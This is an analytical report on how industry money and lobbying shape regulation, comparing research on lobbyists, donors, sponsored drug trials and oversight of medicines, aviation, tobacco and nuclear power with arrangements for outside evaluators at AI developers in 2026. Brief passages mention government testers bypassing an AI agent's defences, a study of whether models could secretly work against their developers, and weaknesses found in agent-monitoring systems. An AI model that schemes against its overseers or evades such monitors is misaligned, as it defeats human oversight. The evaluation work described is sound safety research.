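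*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) studied about 37,000 lobbyists between 1999 and 2008. It counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaign, and looked at politicians who changed committees. If a politician moved from health to defence, for example, connected lobbyists were more likely to take up defence too. A politician and a connected lobbyist had 17 to 77 per cent more new subjects in common than an unconnected pair, depending on the statistical controls. Lobbyists followed only politicians of their own party, and lobbyists without a speciality followed more often.

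The study also found signs that politicians value expertise. About 26 per cent of the specialist lobbyists connected to a politician belonged to the other party, compared with about 17 per cent of the non-specialists. One would expect this difference if politicians sometimes wanted information from people who disagreed with them, as Krishna and Morgan's model of opposing advisers suggests they should. But specialists from the other party made up only 7.6 per cent of a politician's connected lobbyists, while non-specialists from the same party made up 59.1 per cent.

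Clients paid more for contacts than for expertise. The average lobbying report filed by an outside firm was worth $63,200. A lobbyist connected to a relevant politician added 8 to 10 per cent to that value, or roughly $5,000 to $6,300. A specialist in the subject added 3 to 5 per cent, or about $1,900 to $3,200. Lobbyists also earned more when their party was in power, but specialists did not earn more when Congress became busy with their subject.

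Bertrand and colleagues measured both connections and expertise roughly. Donations, their measure of connections, identified only about 40 per cent of the pairs of lobbyists and former employers that Blanes i Vidal and colleagues had found. They defined a specialist as someone who devoted at least a quarter of their work, by value, to the same subject every year. That definition would include a lawyer who always lobbied on energy but exclude an engineer who lobbied on many subjects. Prices also reflect scarcity, so the low premium for expertise may mean only that Washington already had plenty of specialists.

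### Meetings for donors

In 2013 the liberal campaign group CREDO Action asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. All the members who would attend had given money to political campaigns. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three with similar voting records and districts, and randomly chose one office in each group to receive an email about "local campaign donors". The other offices received the same email, but about "local constituents".

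| Most senior person offered | Offices told about constituents | Offices told about donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including the legislative director | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 56.7% | 51.6% |

Describing the visitors as donors got the group meetings with more important people, but not more meetings. Each office received one of the emails at random, so the donors' views or social standing cannot explain the difference. The email did not claim that the visitors had given to the politician whose office received it, so the offices may have been responding to the prospect of future donations.

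The percentages in the top row come from small counts, eight offices out of 64 and three out of 127. Kalla and Broockman calculated that chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment also covered only one group, one party and one bill. It offers little evidence about legislation, because only nine of the legislators went on to sponsor the bill and Congress never voted on it.

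Other research on political donations is much less consistent. In an earlier experiment, Chin, Bond and Geva (2000) found that congressional staff gave requests from political action committees no preference over those from constituents. Kalla and Broockman also cite a 2003 survey of research on campaign money in which more than three-quarters of the findings were inconclusive or went against the expected result. They warn that such findings may hide a real effect. For example, if donors give most to politicians whose support is doubtful, those politicians may still vote against the donors more often than reliable allies do.

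### Charities that comment alongside their donors

An official who hears the same argument from a company and a charity may reasonably count it as two opinions. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) examined whether officials can safely do so. It matched grants listed on the tax forms of large American companies' charitable foundations to comments that companies and non-profits had sent to federal agencies about proposed rules since 2003.

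"Hall of Mirrors" (Bertrand et al., 2021) found that a charity was more likely to comment on the same rule as a company shortly after receiving money from the company's foundation. The charity's comment also resembled the company's more closely than other charities' comments did. The researchers checked that the charities were not using similar words to argue the opposite. When charities the foundation had recently funded also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to what the company had written.

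Suppose a chemical company's foundation gives money to a health charity, and six months later the company and the charity both tell the government that a proposed limit on a solvent is too strict. The charity may have changed its view to please the donor, or it may already have held that view and used the grant to pay someone to write the comment. The second case involves no dishonesty, but officials would still have heard from the charity because the company paid. *Hall of Mirrors* is therefore a reason for caution about relying on competing groups to expose each other's bias, since officials may not know that one group is funding another.

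The main weakness is that an agency can discuss a company's argument at length and then reject it, so a similar discussion does not prove that the company changed the rule.

*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), by most of the same team, estimates that 6.3 per cent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That giving would not appear in lobbying reports, but it equals 35 per cent of what was spent on federal lobbying and 2.5 times what corporate political action committees gave. In one of the paper's tests, companies' foundations gave more to charities in a politician's district after the politician joined a committee that mattered to the company.

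### Sponsored drug studies

Medicine has the most evidence on whether funding affects research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who funded the research. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27 per cent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 per cent of the sponsored ones would.

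The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual checks of quality, and they more often kept patients and doctors from knowing who had received the drug. Any bias probably enters through choices that those checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often.

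The main doubt about the review is that manufacturers may choose to sponsor trials of drugs they have reason to think will work, in which case some of the gap reflects good judgement. The review also found no clear difference in how often studies reported harmful side effects, though the evidence was thin.

Officials outside medicine see similar research in public comments. According to Tran and colleagues, Hemmerich and others studied American tobacco rules and found that opponents relied more than supporters on sources that had not been peer reviewed or whose authors had conflicts of interest.

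### Business comments and final rules

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) found that American federal agencies tended to change draft rules in the direction that businesses wanted, and showed no such tendency towards other commenters. The study examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, recording whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation and whether the final rule was stricter or looser than the draft. Its findings challenged early research on American rulemaking, which had found little evidence that businesses had unusual influence.

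Most of the rules were routine and drew little public attention, so the results might differ for controversial rules. Businesses may also have had better arguments, since a factory owner is more likely than anyone else to notice that a deadline is impossible to meet. The study could not distinguish agencies that gave in to pressure from agencies that corrected a mistake. It also began with the published draft, so it would have missed any lobbying that shaped the draft itself.

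Alexander Love found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time, which is a reason to doubt that they are so easily influenced. According to Tran and colleagues, his research covered rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks agencies do this to keep the policy they wanted while protecting themselves in court, where they may have to show that they considered the objections. Computer analyses of large numbers of comments have also found weak links, at best, between what commenters asked for and what the final rules contained.

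Love's results are compatible with those of Yackee and Yackee, because an agency could reject two-thirds of the requests it cites and still loosen the rule by accepting the rest. But his findings make some common evidence of influence much less convincing, since an agency may name a company throughout its explanation of a rule and still have rejected every request the company made.

### Mortgage lenders before the financial crisis

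*A Fistful of Dollars*, by the International Monetary Fund economists Deniz Igan, Prachi Mishra and Thierry Tressel, examines American mortgage lending in the years before 2008. It uses lobbying reports to identify lenders that had lobbied on mortgage rules, including bills against abusive lending, and compares their loans with those of other lenders in the same areas.

The lenders that lobbied took more risks. They lent more relative to borrowers' incomes, sold more of their loans to investors, and expanded faster. During the crisis, borrowers fell behind on payments more often in the areas where these lenders had grown most, and the lenders' shares did worse during its main events.

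These lenders may have lobbied to keep risky lending legal, or because they expected the government to rescue them. Alternatively, overconfident managers may have both lent carelessly and sincerely opposed rules they thought unnecessary. The study could not fully separate these explanations, because lenders chose for themselves whether to lobby. It also does not show that the rules would have been tighter without their lobbying. The finding is still useful to a regulator under either explanation, because the companies arguing against a safeguard included many of those that most needed it.

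### When the richer side does not win

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists took a random sample of 98 issues that Washington lobbyists were working on. They followed the issues for up to four years and interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. They identified the sides in each dispute, added up each side's money, staff and connections, and checked who got what they wanted. A side's resources only weakly predicted its success.

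Policy did not change in about six cases out of ten. Defenders of an existing policy have an advantage because they can block a bill at any of the stages it must pass. Each side also tended to include both richer and poorer groups, so neither was much richer than the other. For example, a large company might be allied with a small charity and opposed by another large company.

These results are strong evidence that an industry cannot simply buy a law, but weaker evidence that money does not matter. Existing policy may already favour whoever was powerful when it was made, so a company that defends it successfully could be benefiting from lobbying done twenty years earlier. The sample also excludes problems that no lobbyist was working on, and those probably affect people without much money. If companies spend most when they are in danger of losing, they will often lose after spending heavily,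 even if the spending improves their chances.

### What should carry over to AI

AI companies probably pay for lobbyists' contacts in the same way that clients did in tax and health care. In January 2026, for example, Anthropic hired an outside firm founded by former aides to Democratic senators. If the earlier results hold, firms like that should earn more from AI companies when Democrats control Congress, regardless of what their lobbyists know about AI. Researchers will be able to test this because thousands of lobbyists now report working on AI.

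The low price of expertise is less likely to carry over to AI. A congressional office can find many people who understand health insurance, but few who have trained a frontier model, and most of those work for developers. The two studies of lobbyists also provide little evidence about engineers and researchers on company policy teams, who are often not registered lobbyists. Tran and colleagues report that former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. An AI regulator with few specialists would probably value such comments more and be less able to check them.

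The chief executive of OpenAI or Anthropic is famous enough to meet almost any legislator without donating, so the experiment is more relevant to smaller groups, which compete for the time of the same senior staff. The experiment also suggests that a super PAC such as Leading the Future could influence politicians it has never supported or attacked, if they respond to what a donor might do next. A study that counted only the money spent on each politician would miss this influence.

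The findings on charities and sponsored research should apply at least as strongly to AI. A few companies fund much of the research and many of the groups that comment on AI policy, and they can also give academics computing power that those academics may not otherwise be able to afford. The child-safety coalition that OpenAI funded in California raised the same problem as the grants in *Hall of Mirrors*, because some of the people who heard from it did not know that OpenAI was paying. A developer that tests its own model also makes choices similar to a drug company's, such as which dangers to test for and which older model to use for comparison. Outsiders have far more experience of spotting such choices in drug trials than in AI evaluations.

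Business influence over routine rules will matter more as governments work out the details of AI laws. American agencies have issued few binding rules for frontier developers, so there is little to compare with Yackee and Yackee's sample. The closest match so far is the EU's code of practice, whose drafters made specific changes that companies had requested. Technical standards and instructions for auditors will attract even less public attention, and companies may find them easier to shape than a bill in the news.

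Baumgartner's findings on the advantage of existing policy fit the American fight over preemption well. The companies and politicians who wanted to block state AI laws needed Congress to act, and despite their resources they lost 99 to 1 in the Senate. The same advantage helps opponents of a national safety law, because there currently isn't one. Europe is a partial exception, because companies obtained a delay even though the AI Act was already law, but late technical standards gave legislators another reason to grant it.

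There are too few frontier developers for the usual statistics to help much. Igan, Mishra and Tressel could compare many lenders, but an average of six companies would be unreliable, since a single unusual one could reverse the result. Disagreement among the six may be more informative. OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied against each other on liability in Illinois, so legislators heard well-funded arguments from both sides. The developers wanted much the same things on faster permits for power lines and simpler government purchasing. If the older research is a guide, their money should have the most influence on issues like these, where they agree and no company of similar size has a reason to object.

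## How other regulated industries separate advice from advocacy

Officials who regulate medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors also depend on companies for technical knowledge. Over several decades, they have tried several ways of using that knowledge without letting the companies decide the outcome. These arrangements differ in who gives the advice, who pays for it and what the public can see, and some have worked much better than others.

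### Medicines

Drug companies pay for much of the US government's review of their products. Under a 1992 law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges a fee, now more than $4 million, for a typical application to sell a new drug. In return it aims to finish most reviews by agreed deadlines. Every five years FDA officials negotiate the fees and deadlines with the industry, and Congress then renews the programme. During the negotiations, the FDA must meet patient and consumer groups at least monthly, and it must publish minutes of its talks with the industry.

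Within a decade, the typical time to approve a drug fell from about two years to about one. A company pays the fee when it applies and cannot choose its reviewer, so the fee does not directly reward the FDA for approving the drug. The FDA's review deadlines may have done some harm, though. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than others. The FDA disputed the analysis.

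The FDA consults committees of outside experts. Members must declare their financial interests, and someone with a conflict can take part only if the FDA publishes a waiver. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied the votes of nearly 1,400 members. Those whose only financial tie was to the drug's maker supported the drug more often than members with no ties, but those with ties to both the maker and its competitors did not.

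The FDA's advisory committees cannot bind the agency. In November 2020 none of the eleven committee members who voted on the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm accepted its main trial as sufficient evidence that it worked. The FDA approved it the following June, and three members resigned. A congressional inquiry later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with the manufacturer, Biogen. Because the committee had voted in public, outsiders could see that the agency had rejected independent advice.

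Inside drug companies, medical staff are supposed to work separately from sales staff. Under draft FDA guidance, the medical department should answer doctors' questions about unapproved uses of a drug. But separate job titles were not enough at Parke-Davis. The company hired the biologist David Franklin in 1996 as a "medical liaison" to discuss science with doctors, and he reported that it was using its liaisons to promote an epilepsy drug, Neurontin, for unapproved uses. In 2004 Parke-Davis's parent company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $430 million. Franklin's complaint had force because promoting unapproved uses was illegal, whereas Anthropic's lobbyists would break only the company's own promise if they began directing its Institute's research.

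### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers check designs on its behalf, because it could never hire enough engineers to do all the work itself. The manufacturers pay these employees. Before 2009 the FAA appointed those at Boeing and dealt with them directly. Boeing then began to choose and manage them itself under a broader form of delegation. By the late 2010s about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and the FAA office overseeing them had a few dozen staff.

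Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, new flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The House Transportation Committee's final report on the crashes, published in September 2020, cited minutes from 2013 in which Boeing staff planned to present the software as a change to an existing function, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed with the plan. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

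Official inquiries disagreed about how flawed the delegation system was. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries found that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess it independently. A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary considered delegation sound and wanted to improve it rather than end it.

In December 2020 Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers' employees, but changed the terms. The FAA now approves each employee who acts for it and assigns them advisers from its own staff. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the law penalises managers who interfere. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's changes had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees but not removed them, because Boeing still influenced their pay and risk of being laid off.

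### Tobacco

In December 1953 the heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York to respond to evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. The following month they ran advertisements in more than 400 newspapers, announcing a research committee and promising to cooperate closely with public health officials.

Tobacco companies paid for the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton helped to set up and run. The committee gave grants to respected scientists, many of whom did sound work. But it favoured general cancer research over studies that tested whether cigarettes caused the disease, and its spokesmen kept telling the public that the question was open. The companies agreed to close the committee's successor in a 1998 legal settlement. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

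The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which took effect in 2005, is a response to this history. Under Article 5.3, governments must protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines adopted in 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, to hold those meetings in public where possible, and to refuse partnerships and offers of draft legislation. Companies may still supply facts about their products. More than 180 countries and other parties have joined the treaty, but the US has not ratified it, and many members have implemented only some of the guidelines.

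### Nuclear power and chemicals

After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in March 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other companies inspect and grade each plant roughly every two years. The grades are not public, but the chief executives see them at a private meeting, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums.

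A bad grade did not always bring quick improvement. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, shut it down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that top managers were at fault, and two of those managers soon left. The inspections also did not prevent severe corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through almost the entire thickness of the reactor's lid.

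The industry's overall record still improved. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO was not solely responsible for the improvement.

American chemical companies started Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but in the early years they assessed their own compliance. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared more than 3,000 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. Pollution fell across the industry, but relative to similar plants, members improved more slowly than non-members.

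Later work by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that Responsible Care increased pollution, but that it reduced accidents by about two-thirds. Companies suffer much of the loss from an explosion at their own plant, while the people who live nearby suffer most of the harm from pollution. That may explain why members kept their promise on safety better than their promise on pollution.

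INPO did better than Responsible Care for several reasons. It had few members, and they ran similar equipment and feared that another accident anywhere would close all their plants. Outsiders inspected the plants, and poor grades could raise insurance costs or embarrass a chief executive in front of competitors. Joseph Rees, whose 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* describes the institute, argued that its authority also depended on the NRC, which could shut down a plant that ignored its warnings. Responsible Care had many more members and initially no outside inspection or serious penalty, so a heavy polluter could join to improve its reputation and change very little.

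Like nuclear companies, frontier developers are few in number, and an accident at one could bring strict rules for all of them. But the Frontier Model Forum does not inspect or grade its members, and no American regulator licenses frontier models.

### How AI compares

| Safeguard | Practice in the older industries | AI practice in December 2026 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Drug companies must register most trials and report the results | California requires safety frameworks and incident reports, but no register lists the tests a company has started | Falls short |
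| Conflict rules | FDA advisers must declare their interests and may need a waiver | Evaluators have a voluntary standard | Falls short |
| Independent testing | Regulators review company tests before a drug or aircraft goes on sale | Some developers admit outside evaluators, a few of whom can publish without approval | Falls short on legal force, but goes further than INPO on publication |
| Government expertise | FDA, FAA and NRC staff can refuse approval | American and British institutes test models by agreement; the European Commission can demand access | Falls short in the US and Britain, closer to the norm in the EU |
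| Exclusion of industry | Strict limits on contact apply mainly to tobacco | No comparable limits | Matches the norm outside tobacco |

A rule can also be less effective than it looks. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found in 2020 that only about 41 per cent of the drug trials covered by American reporting rules had published results on time. Even so, officials can use a public register to see which studies are missing results and ask about them.

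### Does the tobacco comparison work?

The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* states that AI companies use techniques similar to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. It summarises a paper by Birhane and colleagues, in which the comparison is based on earlier research that the paper cites. Birhane and colleagues counted methods of influence only in news about AI, so their count cannot show how similar the industries are.

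AI companies share some practices with other regulated industries, such as funding academics, working through trade associations and paying for groups whose names do not reveal their backers. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) compares their election spending with that of oil and drug companies. But most large industries do these things, including some whose advice officials need.

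The industries differ most in how far their interests conflict with the public's. Cigarettes harm customers when used as intended, and health officials want people to stop smoking. AI has dangerous uses, but officials also want hospitals and schools to benefit from it. Article 5.3 treats tobacco companies like the advisers in Crawford and Sobel's model who are too biased for anything they say to be informative. An AI company's bias is not always that large. For instance, it may want nearly as much protection against model theft as the public does.

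Officials also needed tobacco companies less than they need AI developers. By 1950, outside researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer by comparing patients who smoked with those who did not. Much of the evidence about AI comes from developers' unreleased models and internal records. If officials refused to meet developers, they would have to obtain that evidence by law or do without it. Tobacco companies did keep important secrets, such as their research on nicotine, and many came out through lawsuits. That experience supports compulsory disclosure as much as it supports excluding companies.

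Tobacco companies denied the main danger of their product, while the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicised the dangers of theirs. The comparison with tobacco fits better where a company has been slow to acknowledge a harm. OpenAI's economists reportedly found it difficult to publish on job losses, and Meta's research on teenagers became public only through a former employee. On these subjects, an official could reasonably copy one part of the tobacco rules and refuse to rely on company-funded research unless the researchers control what they publish.

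### Remedies for AI

#### Publishing contacts and funding

Research on tobacco has led to proposals for binding rules on meetings between officials and companies, and Birhane and colleagues recommend such rules for AI. The FDA's published minutes show that a regulator can negotiate with an industry and keep a public record. The EU and British lists of officials' meetings with AI companies rarely show what a company asked for. Neither the United States nor Britain has a general rule requiring companies to publish the advice they send to officials in private. Full publication would let an official compare the requests a company makes to different audiences. It could also push the frankest conversations into informal settings, so companies would need a way to keep trade secrets and reports of new security flaws confidential.

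A 2010 law created a public database where American patients can look up what drug companies have paid their doctors. A similar database for AI could show which academics and think tanks receive money or free computing power from developers. But the drug database leaves out payments to patient groups, and an AI database with the same gap would have missed OpenAI's funding of the child-safety coalition in California. The EU's Transparency Register already requires many non-profits to name their largest funders, but it covers only groups that register.

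#### Government testing

The American and British institutes that test AI models have already produced useful results. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. CAISI's staff first thought OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then found a way around those defences and built an attack that worked about half the time.

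OpenAI chose to publish this success, so it does not show what would happen if a company and an institute disagreed. The agreements are voluntary, so OpenAI could end its agreement. An institute would be more like the FDA if the law let it demand access and delay a release, and if fees from developers paid for its staff. The EU comes closest, because the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model for evaluation.

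#### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluation, in which outside researchers work inside a developer for weeks or months, was the remedy that progressed fastest in 2026. Amodei and Altman had promised it. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter setting out what its signatories thought credible evaluation required. They said evaluators should control their own reports, have no other significant business with the company, get the same access as its highly privileged staff, and have funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

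Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full reports.

##### Anthropic

Ten days later, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, offices and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessors have. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot block METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material.

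Anthropic has given six METR researchers employee-level access, an arrangement it compared to banking, where government examiners work inside the largest banks (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes it as borrowed from nuclear power, where Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors work full-time at each plant. American regulations give those inspectors the same access as regular plant employees, which is similar to what Altman promised for AI. But the NRC chooses the inspectors and backs them with its legal authority. METR has no such authority, although it can publish findings about Anthropic that a bank examiner would have to keep confidential.

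METR's terms are the best that Anthropic offers. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. That conflicts with the letter's condition on commercial ties. Accenture might still do careful work, but it would have more to lose than METR from a damaging report.

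##### OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The AI newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies.

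Apollo can freely interview only staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal, which is a useful protection because readers would at least know that something was missing.

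Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but an official should not treat it as an independent audit.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of a research team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the agreements' published terms support much of the article's criticism.

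##### Can the evaluators be independent?

Earlier outside work shows that short visits can be productive. METR reports that its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and later helped do the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows the limits of depending on a company's goodwill. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. Reuters reported that a more complete set of records arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. METR and its partner, Redwood Research, praised the access they eventually received, but said that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting evaluators had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. NRC inspectors don't face this pressure because they don't depend on invitations. METR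 and Redwood stood by their findings and, to their credit, disclosed the pressure.

Staff inside the company may also hesitate. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but other employees may become more cautious either way.

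Evaluators can have conflicts of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum refers to a voluntary standard called AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's checks miss recent employment at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to evaluators can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These weaknesses do not show that any particular evaluator has slanted a report, but FDA-style declarations could partly fix them.

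To protect trade secrets, the companies have considered barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This restriction could bias evaluators towards the developer they work with. In Pham-Kanter's study, the FDA advisers who leaned towards a drug's maker were those with ties to that company alone. An evaluator who works for several developers can also compare them and depends less on any one of them.

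The White House accord extended the general idea to four more companies but set no terms for the reviews. The companies start from very different positions. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, rated OpenAI best at assessing risk and gave xAI a failing grade.

AI evaluators can secure funding more easily than independence from developers. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it should be able to survive without developers' fees, but it still needs their permission to do its evaluation work. Under the current agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and decide whether to invite them back. The FDA and the NRC also get much of their money from the companies they regulate, but the agencies choose the reviewers. A levy on frontier developers could work the same way, with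 a public body selecting the evaluators and paying them regardless of their findings.
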